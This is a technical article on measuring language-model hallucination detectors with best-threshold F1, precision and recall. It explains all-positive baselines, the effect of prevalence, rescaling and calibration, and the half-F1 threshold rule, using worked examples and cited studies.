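# Best-threshold F1, precision and recall as measures of hallucination detectors

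## How a confidence score becomes a precision, a recall and an F1

A language model's answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are content that is false or that the source it should rest on does not support. A hallucination detector typically gives each answer a score and flags the answers whose score reaches a threshold. Researchers compare the flags with labels from people or from another model, and summarise the comparison as precision, recall and F1. All three change with the threshold, so many papers report the best F1, which is the highest F1 at any threshold, often with the precision and recall at that same threshold.

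### Detector scores

Below, a higher score means a more suspect answer. Many tools produce a confidence score instead, which can be converted by subtracting it from 1, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes a suspicion score of 0.1.

The scores that need the least computation use the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, turn these probabilities into a confidence by taking either their geometric mean or their minimum. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.3, so the answer gets a suspicion of 0.4 with the geometric mean and 0.7 with the minimum.

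When a service does not disclose token probabilities, a detector can put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree, on the theory that made-up answers vary more than correct ones. The simplest version counts exact matches, so it gives a lower score to answers that differ only in wording. Better versions use a second, smaller model to estimate whether two answers contradict each other. Another approach uses a language model to judge the answer directly. Bouchard and Chauhan convert the judge's "correct", "not sure" and "incorrect" to confidences of 1, 0.5 and 0.

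Researchers with full access to the model can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal states, which are the arrays of numbers it computes while writing. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) do this in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* for models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks. They use the routing as part of the evidence.

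### From scores to counts

None of these scores decides anything yet. The documentation of a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, separates the statistical problem of estimating how likely it is to rain from the decision whether to take an umbrella. The threshold belongs to the second problem. Once someone fixes it, every answer falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

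| | Hallucinated answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The positive class here is the hallucinated answers. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated.
- Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags.
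- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct answers that the detector flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. With precision 1 and recall 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it directly in counts, which makes the arithmetic easier:

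F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) converts F1 to F1 / (2 − F1), which equals TP / (TP + FP + FN). This is the share of answers the detector got right, among those that are hallucinated, flagged or both. An F1 of 0.75 corresponds to a share of 0.6, though the F1 itself is not the probability of anything.

Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. Call their share of the data the prevalence, π. The detector flags a share TPR of the hallucinated answers, which amounts to π·TPR of the whole set, and a share FPR of the correct ones, which amounts to (1 − π)·FPR. So

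precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Changing the mix of classes changes precision, and therefore F1, but not recall or the false positive rate, because each of those is computed from a single class. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested this formula on simulated data. Williams used it to rescale a classifier's precision-recall curve for 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and the result closely matched the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

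The share of answers that are hallucinated can greatly affect a detector's precision. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from small language models and found hallucination rates ranging from 93 percent in one subject area to about 2.5 percent in another. A detector with a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of one in six in both areas would have a precision of 0.98 where the hallucination rate is 93 percent and 0.10 where it is 2.5 percent. When positives are rare, precision is often very low unless the threshold is so strict that recall is low too (*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, 2024).

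AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Current detectors are often closer to 0.5 than to 1. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using a language model to label each answer as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers. For one small Llama model, the average AUROC was 0.58 for the model's own stated confidence, about 0.69 for one score based on agreement between repeated answers, and 0.75 for one of the probes.

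An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinations. Cherif found this with three of the six methods, though the difference was slight, and reversed their scores before reporting results. This is reasonable for a comparison, but Cherif needed the labels to know which scores to reverse.

### Ten answers, ten thresholds

A made-up example shows how to find the best F1. A detector has scored ten answers, four of them hallucinated (H) and six correct (C). From most to least suspect, the order is H H C H C C H C C C. Each row of the table sets the threshold at one answer's score, and the detector flags that answer and every answer above it.

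| Threshold | Answer | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | H | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | H | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | H | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | H | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
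| 0.30 | C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | C | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | C | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The best F1 is 0.75, with four answers flagged. Flagging every answer, as in the last row, still gives an F1 of 0.57. The AUROC is 0.83, because the hallucinated answer ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs of one H and one C.

A program finds the maximum in a single pass. It can skip the separate counts of false positives and false negatives, because 2TP + FP + FN is just the number of flagged answers plus the number of hallucinated ones:

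```
sort the answers by score, highest first
P = number of hallucinated answers
TP = 0, best = 0
for k = 1 to n:
    if answer k is hallucinated: TP = TP + 1
    if answer k+1 exists and has the same score: continue
    F1 = 2 * TP / (k + P)
    if F1 > best: best = F1, threshold = score of answer k
```

No threshold can separate two answers with the same score, so a judge that returns only 0, 0.5 or 1 allows very few ways to split the answers. When all scores are distinct, F1 rises at every H and falls at every C, except that it stays at zero until the first H. The maximum therefore always occurs at a hallucinated answer.

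The thresholds 0.75 and 0.50 have nearly the same F1 scores, 0.75 and 0.73. On a thousand answers with the same mix and error rates, the 0.75 threshold would flag 400, including 100 false alarms, and miss 100 hallucinations. The 0.50 threshold would flag 700, including 300 false alarms, and miss none. A hospital with staff to check every flag might well want the lower threshold, but a search engine that hides flagged answers from its users probably would not.

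A small change in the ranking can move the best F1 from one threshold to the other. If the fourth and fifth answers swap places, the order becomes H H C C H C H C C C. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.79 and the best F1 from 0.75 to 0.73, but the best threshold now flags seven answers. A paper that reported recall at the best F1 would therefore show an increase from 0.75 to 1.00, even though the detector had become slightly worse.

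Scores with similar AUROC can have very different precision and recall at their best-F1 thresholds. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) scored the names, dates and phrases in biographies written by ChatGPT. They counted an item as hallucinated if it carried a fact that the person's Wikipedia page did not support, which was true of 15 percent of items. They used 17 language models to compute one score, which adjusts token probabilities for whether the likely alternatives would have changed the meaning. With 16 of the models, the best F1 was 0.261, at precision 0.15 and recall 1.0, which means flagging practically every item. With the other model, phi-2, the best F1 was 0.266, at precision 0.261 and recall 0.27, which by the formula above means flagging about 16 percent of items. The AUROC was 0.571 for phi-2 and 0.555 to 0.565 for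 the rest. Yeh and colleagues describe phi-2 as the only model that avoids over-predicting hallucinations with this score. That is true at the chosen thresholds, but the similar AUROCs suggest that all 17 models ranked the items about equally poorly.

F1 does not count true negatives. Adding 90 correct answers that all score below 0.10 to the ten answers leaves F1 at the 0.75 threshold at exactly 0.75, while the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.99 and the false positive rate falls from one in six to one in 96. Hand and colleagues consider this property suitable for document search or fraud detection, where easy negatives are countless and unimportant, but less suitable for medical diagnosis, where correctly identifying a healthy patient is also valuable.

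F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Suppose correct answers are the positive class, so leaving an answer unflagged predicts that it is correct. The threshold of 0.75 now gives an F1 of 0.83 and the threshold of 0.50 gives 0.67, so the two are no longer nearly tied. Flagging only the top two answers beats both, with an F1 of 0.86. An F1 therefore means little unless the reader knows which class is positive, and papers differ on this. Li and colleagues treat hallucinations as positive, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan label correct answers 1.

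### Three ways to report F1

Papers that print an F1 for a detector may have obtained the threshold in quite different ways, and the resulting numbers answer different questions.

The best F1 on the test data comes from running the sweep just described on the same answers for which the paper reports the result. Yeh and colleagues define their F1 this way, as the optimum over all possible thresholds. It is the highest F1 that any threshold can reach on those data, and finding it requires knowing the labels. On new data the same threshold will usually do somewhat worse, because part of its advantage came from chance features of the sample. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and argue that F1 is particularly prone to it. In the ten-answer example, the best F1 is 0.75.

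Researchers choose a transferred threshold on other labelled data and apply it unchanged to the test set. Bouchard and Chauhan split their data into five parts, choose the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning portion and compute F1 on the part they held out. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) chooses one threshold per detector on 100 validation samples and keeps it fixed for 800 test items, although it uses the threshold to compute accuracy. This practice estimates the performance a user can expect after labelling some examples and tuning the detector on them. If the threshold chosen on other data were 0.90, the ten answers would give an F1 of 0.67.

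The estimate holds only as long as the new answers resemble the old ones, and a change in the prevalence of hallucinations is enough to make it wrong. Suppose each of the six correct answers appears six times, so that hallucinations fall from 40 to 10 percent of the data. The detector ranks answers as well as before, with the same AUROC. But F1 at the threshold of 0.75 is now only 0.46, and the best threshold rises to 0.90, where F1 is 0.67.

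A preset threshold, such as a tool's default or a judge's yes-or-no verdict, uses no labelled data. For classifiers that output probabilities, scikit-learn's default is 0.5, and its documentation warns that this may not suit the task. F1 at a preset threshold measures how the tool performs without tuning. On the ten answers, a cut at 0.5 gives an F1 of 0.73, but only by luck. Halving all the scores would leave the ranking and the best F1 unchanged, but no score would reach 0.5 and F1 at that cut would drop to zero. A poor result at a preset threshold can therefore come from a bad ranking or a badly placed cut, and F1 alone isn't enough to tell which. For the same reason, comparing one detector's best F1 with another's F1 at a default threshold favours the first, whatever their merits.

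A single detector can use both a preset threshold and a tuned one. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of machine translation from Sinhala to English, flags a word when its estimated probability of being hallucinated exceeds a preset 0.5. It then flags a sentence when the share of flagged words exceeds a second threshold, which the researchers tuned for F1 on validation data. The tuned threshold was zero in all three training runs, so one flagged word is enough to flag the sentence. Whether a sentence is flagged therefore depends only on whether any word's probability exceeds the untuned threshold of 0.5.

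## Why a detector with no information scores best by flagging everything

Suppose a detector gives every answer the same score. Its threshold can then do only two things. It can flag nothing, for an F1 of zero, or it can flag everything. Flagging everything finds all the hallucinations, so recall is 1. The share of flagged answers that are hallucinated is the same as in the data as a whole, so precision equals the prevalence π. The harmonic mean of the two is

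F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

This is the all-positive baseline. Anyone can compute it from the labels, without running a detector:

| Prevalence (and precision) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.97 |

The best F1 of 0.261 that Yeh and colleagues reported for 16 of their 17 models equals this baseline at a prevalence of 15 percent. An F1 of 0.80 would be impressive where a tenth of the answers are hallucinated, but where three quarters are, it is worse than the score from flagging every answer. An F1 therefore means little without the prevalence. The baseline also depends on which class is treated as positive. If 10 percent of answers are hallucinated, the baseline is 0.18 with hallucinations as the positive class and 0.95 with correct answers.

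### Random scores

A useless detector is more likely to produce varied scores that are unrelated to whether the answers are true. A threshold on these scores can flag any number of answers, but Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging all of them gives the highest F1 on average.

Take n answers, of which a = πn are hallucinated, and let the detector flag c of them. Because the scores are unrelated to the labels, each flagged answer has probability π of being hallucinated, so the expected number of true positives is πc. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, always equals a + c. So

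expected F1 = 2πc / (a + c)

The numerator and the denominator both grow with c, so the proof takes the derivative:

2π / (a + c) − 2πc / (a + c)² = 2πa / (a + c)²

This is positive whenever the data contain any hallucinations, so each additional flag raises the expected F1. The maximum is at c = n, where the formula again gives 2π / (1 + π).

A random detector has an expected precision of π at every threshold, while its recall grows with the number of flags. Loosening the threshold therefore raises F1, which is highest when every answer is flagged. With 100 hallucinations among 1,000 answers, flagging 100 at random gives an F1 of about 0.10, flagging 500 gives 0.17 and flagging all 1,000 gives 0.18. Going from 500 flags to 1,000 adds 450 false alarms and raises F1 by only 0.015. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, falls from 0.82 with 100 flags to 0.10 with 1,000.

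The theorem is about averages, and on any particular dataset the best F1 of random scores will often beat the baseline. For example, a random ranking of two hallucinated answers (H) and two correct ones (C) has six equally likely orders. The best F1 is 1 for H H C C, 0.80 for H C H C and C H H C, and 0.67, the baseline, for the other three, so the average is 0.77. Even the order C C H H, which ranks both correct answers above both hallucinated ones and has an AUROC of 0, has a best F1 of 0.67. No detector can have a best F1 below the baseline, because the threshold can always be set to flag everything.

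When hallucinations are rare, luck can also produce a best F1 at a very strict threshold. Suppose five answers in 100 are hallucinated, for a baseline of 0.095. There is a 5 percent chance that a random detector gives its highest score to a hallucination, and flagging that one answer gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. Lipton and colleagues simulated random scores on a million examples, with 10,000 repetitions for each prevalence. As the prevalence fell, the thresholds that looked best shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing. A recall of 1 is thus a common sign of an uninformative score, but not a necessary one. (Nor is it proof, since a weak but informative detector can reach its best F1 there too.)

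### The platypus problem

Lipton and colleagues came across a real case while assigning biomedical articles subject labels from MeSH, a controlled vocabulary of 26,853 medical terms. For each term, they used linear regression on the words in an article's title and abstract to estimate the probability that the term applied. They compressed the training data to save time, which can erase the signal of very rare words. They then set a separate threshold for each term to maximise macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of all the terms.

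The resulting system assigned several extremely rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. It assigned "Platypus" to 980 articles and "Humans" to 2,346. The best F1 was 0.916 for "Humans" and 0.00047 for "Platypus", which is roughly the baseline for a term that applies to one article in 4,300.

An average over thousands of terms hides a classifier with an F1 of 0.00047, which nobody would use on its own. The same can happen when a paper averages a detector's F1 over several datasets. Lipton and colleagues give the example of two labels with prevalences of 50 and 10 percent. Flagging everything gives an average F1 of 0.42. Predicting only the rare label perfectly would raise the average to about 0.83, while doing so for only the common label would raise it to 0.59. An average F1 therefore depends most on the datasets where the positive class is rare, though a reader might assume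 it weights all datasets equally.

### HalluScan's three subject areas

Hallucination rates vary widely in Cherif's HalluScan (May 2026), mainly because of the choice of questions. Cherif put 50 questions from each of three subject areas to four small models and labelled the answers automatically against reference answers. The models hallucinated in 93 percent of their answers to the science questions, which were ones that people often get wrong. The rate was 74 percent for open-domain questions from Google searches and 2.5 percent for multiple-choice questions about commonsense reasoning, where all five hallucinated answers came from the same model.

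Cherif tuned thresholds for F1 in each area, tested them in all three areas and averaged the results over the six detectors. The F1 column below has the averages for thresholds tuned and tested in the same area. The baselines follow from the hallucination rates.

| Area | Hallucination rate | All-positive baseline | Average F1 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 93% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.600 |
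| Open-domain | 74% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.545 |
| Commonsense | 2.5% | 0.049 | 0.19 | 0.660 |

The detectors had high F1 scores in the first two areas, but flagging everything would have scored higher. Their F1 in the third area was very low, yet about four times what flagging everything would have scored. Cherif lists flagging everything among the study's baselines and notes that its precision equals the prevalence, but does not give its F1. The commonsense results are very uncertain because they rest on only five hallucinations.

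The F1 scores can fall below the baseline because Cherif's definition takes the threshold from a separate validation split. Results were worse when a threshold tuned in one area was used in another. Thresholds tuned on commonsense questions gave an F1 of about 0.4 in the other two areas, while thresholds tuned in those areas gave 0.06 on commonsense questions, barely above the baseline. Cherif attributes this pattern mainly to the areas' different hallucination rates.

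A simple calculation supports this. An expression for F1 in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) simplifies to

F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR·(1 − π)/π)

Setting recall and the false positive rate to 1 gives the all-positive baseline. The imaginary detector with a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of one in six in every area would have an F1 of 0.85 in science, 0.83 in open-domain questions and 0.18 in commonsense, almost the same as the averages Cherif found. The real detectors were worse than this, judging by their AUROC, so the match is not evidence of their quality, but it shows that differences in prevalence alone can produce the whole spread in F1.

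An F1 below the baseline also doesn't prove that a detector is useless. In science, this imaginary detector would find three quarters of the hallucinations and wrongly flag only one correct answer in six, yet its F1 would be 0.11 below the baseline. When 93 percent of answers are hallucinated, false alarms barely lower F1, because there are so few correct answers to flag.

### Raising F1 without a better model

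Whoever assembles the test set often chooses its prevalence. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed how much that choice can matter by deliberately raising F1. They tested a standard anomaly detector, a one-class support vector machine with default settings, on three public datasets. This kind of detector learns only from normal examples, then scores new items by how unusual they are. Arrhythmia has 452 items, 14.6 percent of them anomalies; Thyroid has 3,772, with 2.5 percent anomalies; and KDD Cup has 494,020, with 19.7 percent. They ran each experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

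They began with an orthodox test. They held out 20 percent of the data and set the threshold on the remaining 80 percent, so that the share of items flagged there matched the share of anomalies. They then changed the procedure in three steps:

1. Since the detector trains only on normal items, the anomalies in the training data go unused. Fourure and colleagues moved these into the test set, and set the threshold to flag as many test items as there were anomalies.
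2. They held out 5 percent of the data instead of 20. The test set kept all its anomalies but had only a quarter as many normal items.
3. They chose the threshold with the best F1 on the test set.

The table gives the F1 at each stage, with the all-positive baseline in brackets. The baselines are calculated from each dataset's size and anomaly rate.

| Dataset | Orthodox test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
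|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.451 (0.25) | 0.715 (0.63) | 0.867 (0.87) | 0.888 (0.87) |
| KDD Cup | 0.102 (0.33) | 0.762 (0.71) | 0.940 (0.91) | 0.971 (0.91) |
| Thyroid | 0.446 (0.05) | 0.647 (0.20) | 0.781 (0.50) | 0.803 (0.50) |

AUROC changed by at most 0.01 on any dataset. Most of the increase in F1 came from the first two steps, and tuning the threshold on the test set added only 0.02 to 0.03. On Arrhythmia, F1 nearly doubled, while its lead over the baseline shrank from 0.20 to 0.02.

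KDD Cup also went from the lowest F1 of the datasets in the orthodox test to the highest after step 1, so F1 is a poor guide to which dataset is harder. Fourure and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC instead. They would still move the unused anomalies into the test set, because more positives make the estimate steadier. On Arrhythmia, this cut the standard deviation of the AUROC from 0.065 to 0.020.

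Researchers who build hallucination benchmarks choose how many correct answers to include for each hallucinated one, and that ratio determines the F1 a detector gets by flagging everything. With equal numbers of each, this baseline is 0.67, whatever the hallucination rate in ordinary use.

### The Dutch Draw

Flagging everything is not always the right baseline for other measures. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general method for finding the baseline. Its baseline classifier picks a fixed share of the items at random and labels them positive. The baseline for a given measure is the best expected value over all possible shares.

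Flagging 100 percent of answers gives the best F1, which is the all-positive baseline. The best share to flag for accuracy is either 100 percent or zero, whichever matches the more common class, so the baseline is the larger of π and 1 − π. Flagging any share above zero gives a precision of π. Measures that already correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, have a baseline of zero. If 90 percent of answers are hallucinated, a detector therefore has to score above 0.95 on F1, 0.90 on accuracy and zero on kappa to beat these baselines.

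In *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) prove that no other way of guessing without looking at the data does better, provided that the measure does not depend on the order of the items and the test set is in random order. The second condition rules out a classifier that always outputs the same list of labels and happens to have the right list for one particular dataset.

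Ordinary methods sometimes fail to beat this baseline. Van de Bijl and colleagues tried five standard algorithms on a heart disease dataset of 303 patients, 46 percent of whom had the disease, which gives an F1 baseline of 0.629. Two of the five, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, scored lower. The test set had only about 30 patients, so chance may partly explain the low scores. Van de Bijl and colleagues argue that such a result is a major warning sign, even for a model tuned for a different measure. It is weaker evidence against a detector when prevalence is high, because even the imaginary detector above, with its fairly low error rates, then scores below the baseline.

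### Can rescaling make datasets comparable?

If each dataset has its own baseline, an obvious remedy is to measure how far a detector gets from the baseline to a perfect score. Van de Bijl and colleagues suggest this for scores above the baseline B:

rescaled F1 = (F1 − B) / (1 − B)

Rescaling sets a result equal to the baseline to 0 and leaves a perfect one at 1. This prevents the worst misreadings, such as treating a score of 0.85 on HalluScan's science questions as a success, but the values in between are still not comparable. In the anomaly experiment, the second step changed little except the share of normal items, and the AUROC stayed almost constant. The rescaled F1 nevertheless rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on KDD Cup and fell from 0.23 to just below zero on Arrhythmia, while it stayed at 0.56 on Thyroid.

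A different approach is to recalculate F1 as if every dataset had the same prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference prevalence π₀ and multiply the number of false positives by

π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

before computing precision. Recall needs no adjustment. In the example of ten answers, the threshold of 0.75 gave three true positives and one false positive at a prevalence of 40 percent. For a reference prevalence of 10 percent the multiplier is 6, so precision becomes 3/9 and F1 becomes 0.46. That is the same F1 as when each correct answer appeared six times.

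When F1 is calibrated to a reference prevalence π₀, flagging everything scores 2π₀ / (1 + π₀) on every dataset. With a reference of 40 percent, the hypothetical detector that scored 0.85, 0.83 and 0.18 in HalluScan's three areas would score 0.75 in all of them. When Siblini and colleagues lowered the prevalence from 50 percent to 0.1 percent in a test on a million simulated points, ordinary F1 changed a great deal but calibrated F1 hardly changed. Williams recounts that image recognition researchers had earlier proposed a similar measure, a "normalized precision" at a standard class ratio.

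Evaluators still have to choose the reference prevalence, and their choice can affect which model ranks first. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets by several measures. On the four datasets with less than 1 percent positives, calibrating to 50 percent produced rankings that agreed more closely with AUROC than with the original measures. They advise choosing a reference close to the real prevalence. They add that dependence on prevalence is not always a fault, since it reflects part of a dataset's difficulty. A company deciding whether to install a detector needs to know the detector's precision at the company's own hallucination rate.

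Calibration also assumes that a detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same at the new prevalence. That holds if someone removes correct answers from a test set at random. It is much less certain for datasets with different questions, because a high hallucination rate may mean the questions are harder and even the correct answers look doubtful.

Even with the same prevalence, it is hard to say how much better one score is than another. Van de Bijl and colleagues ask how much information it takes to go from a baseline of 0.5 to a score of 0.9, which might be a little on one dataset and a lot on another. A perfect score may also be out of reach if some labels are wrong. In the later *The Dutch Scaler Performance Indicator* (2025), they replace the perfect score with an imperfect "oracle", which gets each item wrong with a fixed probability, and describe a classifier by its position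 between the Dutch Draw and the oracle. However, the result depends on an estimate of the oracle's error rate.

Rescaling also does not remove the advantage of choosing a threshold using the test labels. Random scores on the four answers had an average best F1 of 0.77, against a baseline of 0.67. A detector with no information therefore averages 0.30 after rescaling.

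## When a weak but informative detector reaches recall of one at its best F1

If a paper reports a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, the threshold with the best F1 flagged every answer. This usually happens when a detector's scores carry no information, but it can also happen when they do, depending on how often the least suspect answers are hallucinated.

### The half-F1 rule

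Suppose a detector flags k answers out of a set that contains P hallucinations, so that F1 = 2TP / (k + P). Someone then loosens the threshold and flags m more answers, h of them hallucinated. The new score is

new F1 = (2TP + 2h) / (k + P + m)

When a detector flags m more answers, h of which are hallucinated, its new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2h/m. F1 therefore rises exactly when the hallucination rate among the added answers, h/m, is more than half the old F1.

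In the example of ten answers, flagging the top four gave an F1 of 0.75, so flagging the next group as well would raise F1 only if its hallucination rate were above 0.375. The next three answers are C, C and H, a rate of 0.33, so flagging them lowers F1 to 0.73.

Lipton and colleagues state the rule in terms of odds. Their Theorem 1 says that the best F1 comes from flagging the answers with a given score if and only if, among those answers,

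hallucinated / correct ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where the counts on the right are those at the optimum. An F1 of 0.75 makes the right-hand side 0.6, and odds of 0.6 to 1 are the same as a rate of 0.375. The proof divides the scores into narrow slices and compares the F1 with a slice flagged to the F1 without it.

The theorem allows any set of slices, but a threshold has to flag everything above a single point. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a threshold is enough if a higher score always means a higher probability of being positive. Real scores may not meet this condition. In *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) argue that thresholding an ordinary classifier's scores can miss the best F1, and that it is better to train several classifiers with different penalties for the two kinds of error.

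The rule is simpler when scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30 percent of answers with a score of 0.3 are hallucinated. The best threshold is then half the best F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. A calibrated detector using the common default of 0.5 therefore tends to flag too few answers to maximise F1.

This explains why the system assigned the rare term "Platypus" to any article with even a tiny chance of being about platypuses. Half the best F1 was only 0.00023 for that term, compared with 0.458 for "Humans".

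The rule also makes the verdict on one answer depend on the others in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10 percent probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the best threshold flags it. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50 percent, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold about 0.33, so the same item is not flagged.

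If missing a hallucination is w times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag answers whose probability of being hallucinated is at least 1 / (1 + w), whatever else is in the batch. Setting this equal to half the best F1, the threshold that maximises F1, gives w = 2/F1 − 1. Choosing the threshold by F1 therefore treats a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm when the best F1 is 0.9, 3 times when it is 0.5 and 9 times when it is 0.2. Few users would want false alarms to matter less because their detector was worse. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues describe maximising F1 as minimising a weighted total of errors when the weights are unknown in advance.

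### When flagging everything is optimal

Flagging everything gives the all-positive baseline, 2π / (1 + π), and half of that is π / (1 + π). By the half-F1 rule, flagging everything is optimal exactly when no threshold leaves behind a group of unflagged answers with a hallucination rate below

π / (1 + π)

This condition needs no assumption about calibration, because it follows from the counts alone.

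For calibrated scores, the same limit follows from an equation for the best threshold, θ, in Chzhen (2019), *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*. In this equation, θπ equals the average, over all answers, of the amount by which each answer's probability exceeds θ, counting zero for those below it. If every probability is above θ, that average is π − θ, so θπ = π − θ and θ = π / (1 + π). In Chzhen's example, every item has a probability of one half, so θ is one third and the best classifier flags everything. The equation uses probabilities but no labels, so researchers with calibrated scores can estimate the threshold from unlabelled data.

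The condition also puts a ceiling on AUROC. In terms of the error rates it says that, at every threshold,

1 − TPR ≥ (1 − π)(1 − FPR)

On a plot of TPR against FPR, the detector's curve must therefore stay on or below the straight line from (0, π) to (1, 1). The area under that line is (1 + π) / 2.

| Prevalence | Lowest hallucination rate allowed in any unflagged group | Highest possible AUROC |
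|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.525 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.55 |
| 15% | 13% | 0.575 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.625 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 43% | 0.875 |
| 90% | 47% | 0.95 |

When hallucinations are rare, a detector needs very little information to avoid a recall of 1 at its best F1. At a prevalence of 10 percent, it only has to find a group of answers with a hallucination rate below 9.1 percent. At 90 percent, it has to find a group with a rate roughly half the average. A recall of 1 from flagging everything is therefore fairly strong evidence of a poor ranking when prevalence is low, but weak evidence when it is high.

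The 16 models for which Yeh and colleagues reported a recall of 1 fit this pattern. The prevalence was 15 percent, so the models' AUROC could be at most 0.575, and it was 0.555 to 0.565. The hallucination rate among unflagged items was not much below 13 percent at any threshold.

HalluScan's science questions are at the other extreme. The imaginary detector from the previous section fell below the baseline there because 80 percent of the answers it left unflagged would be hallucinated, which is above the condition's limit of 48 percent.

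Flagging nearly everything is also common when the positive class is correct answers, which are often the majority. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) studied models that output a probability for a decision instead of text. A gate acts on decisions above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for review. The threshold that maximised F1 made the gate accept 97.2 percent of one model's decisions in Portuguese and 99.7 percent of another model's. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review, the gate should require a probability of 0.9, but for calibrated probabilities the half-F1 rule never sets the threshold above 0.5.

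### Two groups of answers

Suppose a detector sorts 1,000 answers into a suspect half and a safe half. In the suspect half 65 percent are hallucinated, and in the safe half 35 percent, so the prevalence is 50 percent. A random hallucinated answer is in the suspect half with probability 0.65 and a random correct one with probability 0.35. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

0.65 × 0.65 + ½ × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65) = 0.65

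Flagging the suspect half catches 325 of the 500 hallucinations with 175 false alarms, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.65. Flagging everything raises F1 to 0.667, because the safe half's hallucination rate of 35 percent is above the limit of 33 percent. The best F1 is therefore at recall 1 and precision 0.5, the same as for a detector that gives every answer the same score.

If the rates are 70 and 30 percent instead, the safe half's rate falls below the limit, and flagging only the suspect half gives the best F1. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.70. The table shows where the best choice changes.

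| Hallucination rates (suspect, safe) | AUROC | F1, flagging the suspect half | F1, flagging all | Reported precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 65%, 35% | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 66%, 34% | 0.66 | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 67%, 33% | 0.67 | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

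As the AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.67, the reported recall drops from 1 to 0.67, so someone comparing detectors with these two AUROCs by recall would prefer the worse one. The best F1 hardly changes between them, and it is the same for a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 as for one with 0.66.

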